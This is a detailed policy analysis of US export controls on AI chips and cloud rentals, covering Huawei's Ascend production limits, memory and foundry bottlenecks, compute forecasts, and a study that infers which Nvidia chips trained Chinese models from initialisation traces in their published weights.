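Alibaba said the rule could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said the company's shortage of compute could worsen over the next two years. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* predicts that Alibaba will train more of its Qwen models on chips from its own subsidiary, T-Head. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are also thought to hold large stocks of Nvidia chips, and they have priority for the best Chinese ones.

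DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu have neither advantage. They lose money and need new models to attract investors, so a delay could threaten their survival. Within about ten days of the announcement, Reuters reported that Zhipu had postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The article also cites a Bloomberg report of spare data-centre capacity in Asia. If both reports are right, some operators stopped serving Chinese customers well before the February deadline.

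### Malaysia and Nvidia

In the week before the BIS rule, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). These records could help Malaysian companies obtain licences. They would show how many chips a data centre has and how heavily it uses them, but would not identify its customers.

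Nvidia may lose some sales if data centres in Asia cannot replace their Chinese customers, though it could sell the same chips elsewhere while its newer products remain scarce. The tracking technology it announced on 30 November for certain foreign cloud companies would help show that chips had not left a data centre, but Nvidia would need the operator's customer records to find out who rents them.

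### Whether to control cloud access

The main argument for controlling rentals is that the chip rules make little sense without such controls. If the aim is to limit the compute that Chinese developers can train on, it hardly matters whether the chips are in Shenzhen or Southeast Asia. The largest developers were already renting chips abroad, and ChinaTalk estimated that rented chips made up a third of the compute they could use for frontier training. IFP called for tighter limits on foreign cloud access before BIS acted.

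Another reason is to learn how much Chinese companies rent. In April, ChinaTalk argued that the US government could not judge its export controls without this information, and recommended customer checks even if officials did not use them to block anyone. Licence applications and customer records will now provide some of it, but a rule that drove Chinese customers to hidden intermediaries would provide less.

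For the United States, renting also has an advantage over selling, because a cloud company can end a rental within hours, whereas the United States cannot get a chip back once it is in China. A government could therefore allow renting, learn from it, and still cut it off in a crisis. Doing so would not take away models that Chinese developers had already trained, because they would have copied the weights home.

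Controls on renting may also speed up China's effort to do without American technology. Lau predicted that the rule would accelerate the development of Chinese chips, and Alibaba's plans for Qwen are consistent with that. But the Chinese government was already pressing companies to use domestic chips, so the rule can explain only part of any change. Chinese factories are also unlikely to replace a third of the compute for frontier training within a year or two, however high demand is.

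China could regain some of the lost compute in other ways. IFP estimates that smuggled chips supply about a fifth of China's compute, and higher demand would make smuggling more profitable. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research suggests that middlemen could lease capacity in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan. Leasing in either country would be risky for the data centre, since the rule applies worldwide and covers indirect access. The October 2023 rule also required a licence for chips sent to Kazakhstan, and BIS has now restored that requirement.

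The rule's effect depends largely on whether the Commerce Department, which did not write it, enforces it. WilmerHale sees the role of the Treasury and the National Security Council as a sign of disagreement within the government. ChinaTalk doubts that enforcement will be strict, because a week after the rule came out President Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the treatment of linked data centres to be among the main issues. BIS can still change both. It can also weaken the rule without amending it, by approving the licences that data centres request before 17 February.

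## Chips made in China

The November 2026 rule on rented chips sent more Chinese companies to Huawei. According to 聯合新聞網's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年*, by early December some companies that had ordered Huawei's newest accelerator, the Ascend 950DT, in the previous two months expected delivery in the second half of 2027. Huawei designs the Ascend chips, and other companies make the processors and memory and assemble them. US controls make manufacturing and assembly more expensive, and a memory shortage limits how many chips Huawei can sell.

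### Design and fabrication

US rules keep TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Huawei, so Huawei depends on SMIC, China's largest foundry. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, calls SMIC the only Chinese foundry that can make 7-nanometre-class chips. Nvidia last used that generation for the A100 in 2020, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

SMIC cannot buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, so it uses older types of lithography machine and prints each fine layer in several passes (multipatterning). Each extra pass takes machine time and adds a chance of error. Even with multipatterning, SMIC's best mass-production process fits only 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half the 224 million that Epoch AI gives for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing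 efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that a Huawei phone processor made with this SMIC process is also well behind foreign rivals in energy efficiency.

More of SMIC's chips also fail. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, put SMIC's reported yield, the share of working dies, below 50% for the 7-nanometre class, compared with 90% at TSMC. Large dies suffer most, because each is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI illustrates this with a phone processor of 137 square millimetres and an assumed yield of 70%. At the same density of defects, a die of area A yields 0.70 to the power of A ÷ 137:

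- **Phone processor, 137 mm²:** 70%
- **Each of the two dies in the Ascend 950, about 400 mm²:** 35%
- **Each of the two dies in the older Ascend 910C, about 665 mm²:** 18%

By shrinking the dies, Huawei roughly doubles the share that work and lets SMIC fit more on each wafer, so each wafer yields about 3.3 times as many working dies. But the newer 950 is slower, with a total processing performance (TPP) of 8,000, compared with about 12,000 for the 910C. McGuire took this drop as a sign that SMIC was struggling to produce powerful AI chips in quantity.

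### Dies from TSMC

Huawei could use larger dies in the 910C partly because TSMC made many of them. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through Sophgo, a Chinese company that posed as the customer. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies this way. TSMC says it followed all the rules. It stopped shipments to Sophgo and reported the matter to the authorities.

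These dies could have supplied almost all the Ascend chips Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025, so those shipments are poor evidence of what SMIC can make. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, most of them 910Bs with one die each, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs with two. Even if every 2024 chip had contained two dies, Huawei would have needed about 2.5 million dies for both years, before packaging losses.

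The January 2025 foundry rule makes such a purchase harder to repeat, but Patel and colleagues believed in September 2025 that Huawei was still getting network switches and data-centre CPUs from TSMC through shell companies.

### Memory

Huawei also stockpiled foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). BIS announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. By Patel and colleagues' count, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates, out of a total foreign stockpile of 13 million. In 2022, BIS had tried to prevent this kind of stockpiling. A 910C needs eight stacks, so 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million chips.

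Some HBM also reached China after the deadline. Patel and colleagues describe distributors who sent it attached to nonworking chips, because the HBM control does not cover packaged memory. HBM can cost several times the normal price in unofficial channels, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*.

CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary memory chips, should eventually be the main domestic source of HBM. In late October 2026, it was planning limited production of HBM3E, the type that accounted for most HBM revenue worldwide in the second quarter. Only 20% to 30% of its output was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's memory performed more like the previous generation. Huawei and three smaller Chinese chip designers, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, have raised their chip prices by 20% to 50% as memory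 costs have risen.

Huawei's other workaround is to use less HBM. An AI chip answers a request in two stages, prefill and decode. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once and does a lot of arithmetic for every byte it reads. During decode, it writes the answer piece by piece and depends much more on fast memory. Huawei therefore intends the 950PR, the version with slower memory, for prefill.

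Epoch AI infers that the 950PR uses a cheaper kind of memory that CXMT already makes in large quantities. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* instead reports that Huawei's card with this chip carries 112 gigabytes of HBM from a supplier Huawei has not named. The chip has only half the bandwidth of the 910C, which fits Epoch AI's inference better. Huawei may be calling its own custom memory HBM.

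### Packaging

Packaging joins the processor dies and memory into one device. China is strong in packaging because companies such as JCET and Tongfu have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades, and US controls don't cover many of the tools used.

Huawei plans to use this strength to make up for SMIC's processes. It wants the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to be four times as fast as the 950. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to increase transistor density by only 20%, so Huawei would need a further speedup of about 3.3 times (4 ÷ 1.2). Most of that has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Larger dies bring back the yield problem, and Huawei loses more silicon and memory when a bigger package fails.

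Huawei's longer-term plan is LogicFolding, which stacks one layer of processor circuits on another. A stack works only if both dies do. With phone processors that yield 70%, about half of the two-die stacks would work (0.70 × 0.70), before any bonding failures. With 800-square-millimetre dies that yield 12%, only about 1% of stacks would work. Huawei is starting with phone chips and plans its first stacked Ascend for 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to stack dies made with a much denser TSMC process.

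### CANN

Software is the only step that Huawei can improve without restricted machines or parts, but Huawei needs demanding users to find the faults. US controls discourage those users because, as Blablová and Rahman point out, Chinese companies that adopt Huawei's chips risk American sanctions. Blablová and Rahman also report developers' complaints that CANN, Huawei's software for programming its AI chips, crashes often and is poorly documented. Huawei has sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help them move their code from Nvidia's CUDA to CANN.

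To make that work easier, Huawei added hardware to the 950 that supports the way CUDA programs run, although this takes up space on an already smaller die. Huawei has also published much of CANN's code. In December 2026 DeepSeek released the software it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend chips, and other companies can now adapt that software.

DeepSeek's figures suggest that, with good software, the 950DT reaches 30–40% of the performance of Nvidia's B200 in inference. This is more than its total processing performance (TPP) alone would predict, which is 22% of the B200's (8,000 ÷ 36,000). However, the 950DT has half the B200's memory bandwidth, so a result between 22% and 50% is plausible for work that depends on both processing performance and bandwidth. DeepSeek chose what to measure, and its figures do not show how the chip would perform in training, where thousands of chips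 have to exchange data.

The 950DT's memory bandwidth also makes it more competitive on price. Epoch AI assumes the chip costs about $20,000, compared with $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the 950DT provides the same bandwidth per dollar as the B300 but less than a third as much arithmetic per dollar. The $20,000 figure is a guess, and if the 950DT cost 20% to 50% more, it would provide less bandwidth per dollar than the B300.

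### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output of each chip type from the number of chips that each source of memory can support. The last column converts these counts to H100 equivalents (H100e), at 0.51 for a 950 and 0.76 for a 910C, whose 16-bit speed is about three quarters of the H100's.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100e, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
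| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM from CXMT and the smaller XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| **Total** | | **1,500,000** | **870,000** |

Epoch AI's own total for Huawei is 880,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). It expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips with the computing power of 23 million H100s, about 26 times Huawei's total. Nvidia makes almost four times as many chips, and each has nearly seven times the computing power. Even at the high end of Epoch AI's range for Huawei and the low end for Nvidia, Huawei's output is only 6% of Nvidia's.

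Over 40% of Huawei's compute in this estimate comes from chips with foreign memory. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures speculative because it inferred them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors. It attributes about 230,000 of the 1.5 million chips to smuggled memory. That count includes 910Cs that Huawei could make this year because smuggled memory had let it use less of its stockpile in 2025.

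The Chinese HBM is uncertain too. Tom's Hardware found in late November that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume and that nobody had confirmed any production at XMC. Without the 240,000 chips, Huawei's total would fall by about 14%. A Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends supports the total. But Epoch AI took half of the chips in its estimate, the 750,000 950PRs, from another report of Huawei's plans.

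### Whether memory or SMIC is the limit

*China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate constraint than chip design. SMIC was using 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and told customers to expect higher prices. Its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said in November that the industry expected a severe capacity shortage in 2027 that would last until at least mid-2028 (Global Times, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*).

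A rough calculation still suggests that memory limits Huawei more than the supply of processor dies does. A standard wafer holds about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres. If 35% of them work, the 1.07 million 950s in Epoch AI's estimate need about 44,000 wafers a year, or 3,600 a month. In 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. Processor dies would run out before memory only if SMIC's yield were far worse or its capacity much smaller. SMIC's capacity may be the bigger obstacle for other designers, since they share what remains after Huawei's phone and AI chips.

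### Why chip performance becomes the later limit

Huawei's stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) should run out in 2026, so Epoch AI also models a scenario in which Huawei uses only Chinese HBM. It divides Nvidia's advantage in that scenario into differences in how much usable memory each company gets and how much compute each pairs with a gigabyte of memory.

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
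|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73-fold | 11-fold |
| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7-fold | 9-fold |
| **Total compute (the two multiplied)** | **About 200-fold** | **About 100-fold** |

The memory gap shrinks because CXMT is expanding fast. Epoch AI uses forecasts that CXMT will start processing 100,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Huawei could then make the equivalent of about 1 million H100s a year with Chinese HBM alone. That would still be about 1% of Nvidia's output, because Nvidia's chips should improve much faster than Huawei's. Nvidia's lead in memory bandwidth would be smaller, at 32-fold in 2028, so Huawei would be better placed in inference than these compute figures suggest.

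Even with much more smuggled HBM, Huawei's output would remain far below Nvidia's. If Huawei smuggled ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would rise to about 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's. For 2030, Epoch AI makes a much rougher calculation in which China's HBM production grows 18-fold from the end of 2026. Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100e that year, or 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

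Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. It also says that Nvidia's best chip will be 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027, but that figure compares Nvidia's Rubin with Huawei's Ascend 950. Huawei has since moved the Ascend 960DT forward by three quarters, to early 2027, according to Global Times' *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*. If the 960 is twice as fast as the 950, as Huawei plans, Nvidia's chip would be about nine times as fast as Huawei's. Releasing a design earlier does not increase the supply of memory, however, and *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) notes that Huawei admitted it could not meet demand at the event where it announced the earlier date.

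### CloudMatrix 384

Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks to work on one job, mostly using optical cables between racks. Nvidia's comparable system, the NVL72, has 72 chips in a single rack. In both systems, every chip can send data to any other at full speed, but that speed is only 400 gigabytes per second per chip in CloudMatrix, less than half that of a Blackwell NVL72.

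Blablová and Rahman's chip specifications give an idea of the power this takes:

- **CloudMatrix:** 384 × 752 trillion 16-bit operations per second is about 289,000 trillion. At 700 watts each, the chips draw 269 kilowatts.
- **NVL72 with B200s:** 72 × 2,250 trillion is 162,000 trillion. At 1,000 watts each, the chips draw 72 kilowatts.

CloudMatrix therefore has 1.8 times the peak computing speed, but its chips draw 3.7 times the power, so they use about twice as much energy per operation. The real difference is probably larger, because these figures leave out the optical links and switches, and Huawei's system needs many more of them. China has plentiful electricity, so this inefficiency hinders Huawei less than a shortage of chips does.

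Huawei says customers have installed more than 1,000 systems based on the 910C, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each system has 384 chips, that is at least 384,000 chips, more than half the 910Cs that Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to ship in 2025.

The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects up to 8,192 chips. Huawei cannot give every pair a full-speed connection, so messages between distant chips pass through shared links that may be congested. The system's performance depends on whether software can keep the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips. Huawei has not published the measurements that would show this. Chip supply also limits how many of these systems Huawei can build. All the 950s in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 would fill about 130 systems.

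### Other Chinese chipmakers

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of Chinese AI compute production. On its 2026 estimate, this leaves roughly 220,000 H100 equivalents for all other producers.

Cambricon, which specializes in AI chips, is the best known of the others, and ByteDance is an important customer. Alibaba and Baidu also design accelerators. Both run large clouds and can adapt their own models to their chips, so they don't need to persuade outside developers to learn new software first. Moore Threads, which designs graphics processors and AI chips, has less built-in demand. MetaX says its C600, made with an entirely Chinese process, entered mass production in May 2026.

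These companies need manufacturing capacity and memory as well as good designs. In 2022 Biren announced the BR100, allegedly the fastest data-centre chip in the world at the time, but restrictions on TSMC kept Biren from producing it in quantity. The smaller companies now also compete with Huawei for memory from CXMT. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will get 75% of CXMT's high-bandwidth memory in 2026 and 65% in 2028, which would leave its rivals 25% and then 35%. Competition among chipmakers gives buyers some choice, but developers who use several brands have to adapt their code to each.

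### Other estimates

Forecasts for 2026 vary mostly with their assumptions about memory. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026) cites an IFP estimate of 62,000 to 160,000 B300 equivalents from Huawei, or about 210,000 to 550,000 H100e by TPP. The table converts the other forecasts at the rates used above.

| Forecast for Huawei in 2026 | Ascend chips | H100e, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, Chinese HBM only | 250,000–300,000 | 190,000–230,000 |
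| IFP, cited by Feith | Not given | 210,000–550,000 |
| McGuire, median case | 1 million | 630,000 |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | 880,000 |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 2 million | 1.3 million |
| Patel and colleagues, no shortage of HBM | Over 5 million | Over 3.8 million |

Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's output to fall in 2026 without more foreign memory. They considered slower memory unsuitable for the leading language models and did not foresee that Huawei would design half its output around slower memory. Forecasts that treat one bottleneck as fixed therefore call for caution. But even in McGuire's aggressive case, which was meant to exceed every public estimate, Huawei has only 4% of Nvidia's compute in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

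Chinese analysts are more optimistic. In Global Times, a state newspaper, Xiang Ligang said the gap with the international frontier was "no longer wide". Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* reports that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, estimates that Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China. Xu gave no figures, but the claim is plausible for legal sales because so few licensed Nvidia chips reached the mainland. He accepts that each Huawei chip is weaker than Nvidia's best.

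Xu also said Huawei had no plans to export AI chips on a large scale while it could not meet demand at home. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports that foreign customers have instead been able to rent Ascend 950 clusters since 30 November. A 1-billion-yuan cluster for foreign users also opened that month in the coastal city of Shantou, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT*. Foreign developers could use such services to avoid American chips, but their data would be processed in China and they would compete with Chinese companies for scarce capacity.

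### Whether the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking

Global Times' *US chip curb debate cannot stymie China's AI progress* argues that the controls accelerated China's efforts to build an AI industry that can manage without American chips. This is partly true. Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese market before the controls, and customers who could buy its chips freely had little reason to struggle with Huawei's CANN software. Bans on Nvidia's chips gave Huawei those customers, and Chinese officials gave it more by turning away the H20 and most of the H200s.

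But the controls on memory, machines and foundries keep Huawei from serving all its new customers, so extra demand mostly raises prices and lengthens waits. Higher prices can pay for future factories, and there are signs of this. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Huawei would have had much less reason to build factories if TSMC had been free to make its chips.

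Feith rejects the idea that the controls caused China's drive for independence. China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American restrictions, and its policy of self-reliance is older than the chip controls. A national plan from 2017 had already named AI hardware as a weakness. These examples show that Beijing would have supported chipmakers without the controls, but not that those chipmakers would have won customers from Nvidia. CXMT's rapid growth also has a source besides the controls, since it earned its record 2026 profits from ordinary memory during a price boom.

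It is hard to estimate how many chips Huawei would have produced without the controls, but Patel and colleagues' last scenario gives an upper bound for its output without one of them, the restriction on HBM. With enough HBM, Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026, with more than four times the compute in Epoch AI's estimate. Those chips would have needed about 40 million stacks of HBM during a worldwide memory shortage, so Huawei would probably have made far fewer. Even half as many would have given China about twice the compute now expected from Huawei.

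If none of the controls existed, Huawei could use TSMC's denser processes, and Chinese developers could buy as many Nvidia chips as they could afford. China would almost certainly have more AI compute, a larger share of it from Nvidia, and a weaker domestic supply chain. China's choices suggest it would have preferred this in the short term. Huawei bought dies from TSMC when it found a way to, and Chinese officials asked the United States in 2025 to relax the HBM controls.

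If SMIC and CXMT complete their expansions and Huawei manages to stack large dies, China could enter the 2030s with a supply chain that US officials have fewer ways to interrupt. The controls would then have reduced China's compute in the 2020s but left the United States with less influence in the 2030s.

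## Which chips trained the leading Chinese models

Huawei sells every Ascend chip it can make, but sales figures do not show whether developers train their best models on Ascends or only run finished models on them. Developers disclose some of their training hardware, and officials and journalists have made allegations about the rest. Since November 2026 there has also been physical evidence from the published weights of some models, which preserve a trace of the chip that created them.

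### What developers disclose

DeepSeek was unusually open about V3, stating in its December 2024 technical report that it had trained the model on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s. Nvidia could sell that chip in China until the October 2023 rule, so DeepSeek could name it without admitting to anything illegal. Developers would have good reason to hide training on smuggled chips and to advertise training on Chinese ones, so voluntary disclosures probably make Chinese chips look more important in training than they are.

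Many developers don't disclose which chips they used to train their models. Hugging Face examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on its platform in early May 2026, searching each model's description page, code repository and any attached paper for terms that point to a chip supplier, such as "CUDA" for Nvidia or "Trainium" for Amazon. It found no sign of the chips used for over 40% of the models. Many leading American and Chinese developers had trained at least one model on Nvidia chips. Zhipu was the only notable developer that the survey found had trained on Huawei's Ascend chips.

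A search for such terms can give a wrong count, since a page may mention CUDA only to explain how to run the finished model. Finding that a company trained one model on Nvidia chips also reveals little about which chips trained its other models.

### What officials and journalists allege

In December 2025, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported, citing six unnamed people, that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand Blackwell chips. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*, sellers first shipped the chips legally to data centres in Southeast Asia, where Nvidia or its partners installed and tested them. Dealers then took the servers apart, moved them through customs under false pretences and rebuilt them in China. They favoured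 servers with eight chips, which are easier to transport.

Nvidia called the story "far-fetched", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*. The company said it had no evidence of such phantom data centres but followed up every report of smuggling.

A senior Trump administration official repeated the main claim to Reuters in February 2026. The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release* reports that the official believed the Blackwells were in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not explain how DeepSeek had obtained them, but expected the company to remove technical traces of American chips before releasing the model. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters.

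On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with GB300 chips and of using more GB300s in Thailand, probably to train its models. Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models* reports that Kratsios cited US intelligence sources. Neither the officials nor the journalists published technical evidence that outsiders could check.

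### How weights can identify a chip

On 12 November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit Unemployment Labs, published a study that looked for such evidence in the models themselves. The method uses the random numbers that fill a model before training starts, and *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (Kasanmascheff) describes it in detail.

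A new model needs starting values for its weights. PyTorch, the most widely used software for developing AI models, produces them with an algorithm called Philox. The algorithm takes one number, the seed, and calculates a long sequence of numbers that looks random. The same seed and settings produce the same sequence each time.

A GPU divides this work among many parallel workers, called threads, and each fills positions at regular intervals through the weights. In DePue's simplified example, the first of 48 threads fills positions 1, 49 and 97. With 40 threads, the same three numbers land in positions 1, 41 and 81, so the spacing shows how many threads there were.

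That number depends on the chip. Nvidia's GPUs consist of processing units called streaming multiprocessors, each of which handles up to 2,048 threads in both the Hopper and Blackwell generations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*. The chips differ in how many units they have:

- **H100, H200 and H800 (Hopper):** 132 × 2,048 = 270,336 threads
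- **B200 and B300 (Blackwell):** 148 × 2,048 = 303,104 threads
- **GB200 and GB300 (Blackwell):** 152 × 2,048 = 311,296 threads

Training changes most of a language model's starting weights beyond recognition, but not all. The model has a row of weights for each token it can read, and developers usually reserve some tokens for later use. If a token never appears in the training data, training may leave its row unchanged. Other weights change but keep a faint statistical resemblance to their starting values.

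*SeedPrints*, a separate paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, supports the idea that these traces last. It shows that a model's random starting values slightly bias its predictions and that these biases remain detectable throughout training. The paper uses the biases to identify a model's seed and does not try to identify the chip.

DePue did not know the seeds, so he searched about six trillion combinations of seed and thread layout for ones that reproduced the surviving values. He then tested each promising combination on weights he had kept out of the search. With so many attempts, some wrong combination will fit fairly well by luck. DePue calculated that the best accidental match would be about 8 standard deviations better than a typical random one. The best matches for the six models in his main result were 49 to 1,385 standard deviations better.

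### The matches

| Developer | Model | Processing units | Compatible Nvidia chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 | 132 | H100, H200, H800 |
| DeepSeek | V4-Flash | 148 | B200, B300 |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro | 152 | GB200, GB300 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro | 152 | GB200, GB300 |
| MiniMax | M3 | 148 | B200, B300 |
| Ant Group (payments) | Ling-3.1-flash | 152 | GB200, GB300 |
| Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi, StepFun | Newest models tested | 132 | H100, H200, H800 |

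The six models with Blackwell patterns all came out after March 2026, and earlier models from the same four companies match Hopper. The result for V3 agrees with DeepSeek's own account but cannot confirm that the chips were H800s, because the three Hopper chips have the same number of units. US rules have not always treated those three chips alike, so a Hopper pattern in a model from Alibaba or Zhipu does not show whether the company obtained its chips legally.

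DePue also repeated the calculation on real chips for the two DeepSeek models, which share a seed. An H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values in V3, and a B300 did not, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). For V4-Flash, the B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows bit for bit, another 16 were very similar, and training had partly altered the other eight. The H100 did not reproduce the V4-Flash rows, and changing the seed by one broke the matches for both models. For Kimi K3, DePue rented a GB200, which reproduced all 13 surviving rows.

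The researchers also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it gave the right answer every time (Mahadik 2026, *How Nvidia's export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models*). If the method misread one model in eight, it would get 24 in a row right only about 4% of the time. The result is therefore good evidence of a low error rate, provided the 24 models resemble the Chinese ones.

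AMD's MI300X is the only alternative the researchers identified. It has 304 comparable units, and when DePue switched on only 148 or 152 of them, it produced the same layouts as Blackwell. AMD and Nvidia chips round some numbers differently, so he could test the AMD explanation for V4-Flash. Of the 377 surviving values for which the two makers' chips give different results, 363 matched Nvidia's result and none matched AMD's.

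DePue could not run that test on the other five models, but he considers AMD very unlikely because a developer would have had to set up its chips in the same unusual way throughout. This argument is strongest for MiniMax-M3, because the other four models have the 152-unit pattern. That is exactly half the units in an MI300X, so a developer might produce the pattern by accident if it split each AMD chip in two. Even then, the developers would have used a chip that needs an export licence for China, because US rules restrict the MI300X too.

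### Whether the same chips did the training

A developer could create a model's starting weights on one chip and train the model on others. The study's wording varies on whether Blackwell chips were used for the training. The researchers write in one passage that the four companies "are using that hardware to create their AI models" (quoted in Claburn, *Chinese AI labs are training models on Nvidia's Blackwell despite export controls*), and in another that the pattern "supports, without proving, the inference that Blackwell also performed the training" (quoted in The Vanguard, *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, 2026).

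The inference is reasonable because a training program normally creates the weights as its first step, on the chips that will then train them. A company that wanted to hide its use of Blackwells would also be unlikely to initialise a model on them and then train it on permitted chips. But a long training run may move between clusters, and the pattern would not show this.

A model's pattern can also come from an older model. Moonshot made K3.1-Pro by training K3 further, so the six models come from at most five initialisations. Most of the weights in Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code are Hopper-era, but a small part matches a B200 or B300. Moonshot probably added that part later, when it had access to newer chips.

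DePue found no pattern in DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek may have trained it on other hardware, initialised it with different software or erased the traces, as the American official had expected it to do with the earlier model. Now that the method is public, any developer can remove this evidence by overwriting the unused rows and generating the starting values differently. The absence of a pattern in future models will therefore be weak evidence about which chips trained them.

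### How many chips, and where

DePue also estimated how many Blackwells each training run would have needed from the model's size and the amount of its training data. Fakti.bg's *AI’s “DNA” reveals China’s secrets* gives about 4,500 for Kimi K3, 3,000 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 12,000 for five runs combined. At the study's price of $70,000 per chip, K3's cluster would have cost about $315 million and V4-Pro's $210 million.

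The chip counts are much less reliable than the chip matches. For V4-Flash, the central estimate is 1,000 to 1,500 chips running for six to eight weeks at 35% of their rated speed, and the full range is 250 to 4,500 chips. The estimate also assumes that the chips that initialised the model trained it. In the 12 November revision of the study, the researchers said they were not confident in their chip counts, according to The Vanguard.

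Even if the total is right, it does not show how the companies got access to the chips. No one has reported a US licence for selling Blackwells to them, which leaves diverted chips and rented ones. Renting abroad was generally legal when they trained these models. Either source could have supplied all five runs. At about 2.5 H100e each, 12,000 Blackwells would equal 30,000 H100e, less than 5% of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggled compute. They would also be a third of the 36,000 Blackwells that the Wall Street Journal reported at one installation in Malaysia for ByteDance.

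The chip types are weak evidence that DeepSeek had a second source of chips, such as a rented cluster. V4-Flash matches the B200 or B300, which server makers sell in eight-chip machines like those in The Information's account of DeepSeek. V4-Pro matches the GB200 or GB300, which Nvidia mostly supplies in full racks that are harder to take apart and hide.

Kratsios named the GB300 in his allegation about Moonshot at least five days before the company published K3's weights, which matched a GB200 or GB300. The match makes his claim about the type of chip more credible. It does not help decide whether Moonshot acquired the servers or used them in Thailand. Kratsios has given both accounts, and they have quite different legal consequences.

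### Checks by others

DePue said senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had independently checked his results, but he did not name them. Both companies compete with the developers in the study. By 14 November no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical GPUs, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026). The public code repository covered five sets of weights and left out V4-Pro and K3.1-Pro. Kasanmascheff reports that reviewers could ask for the scripts and test data.

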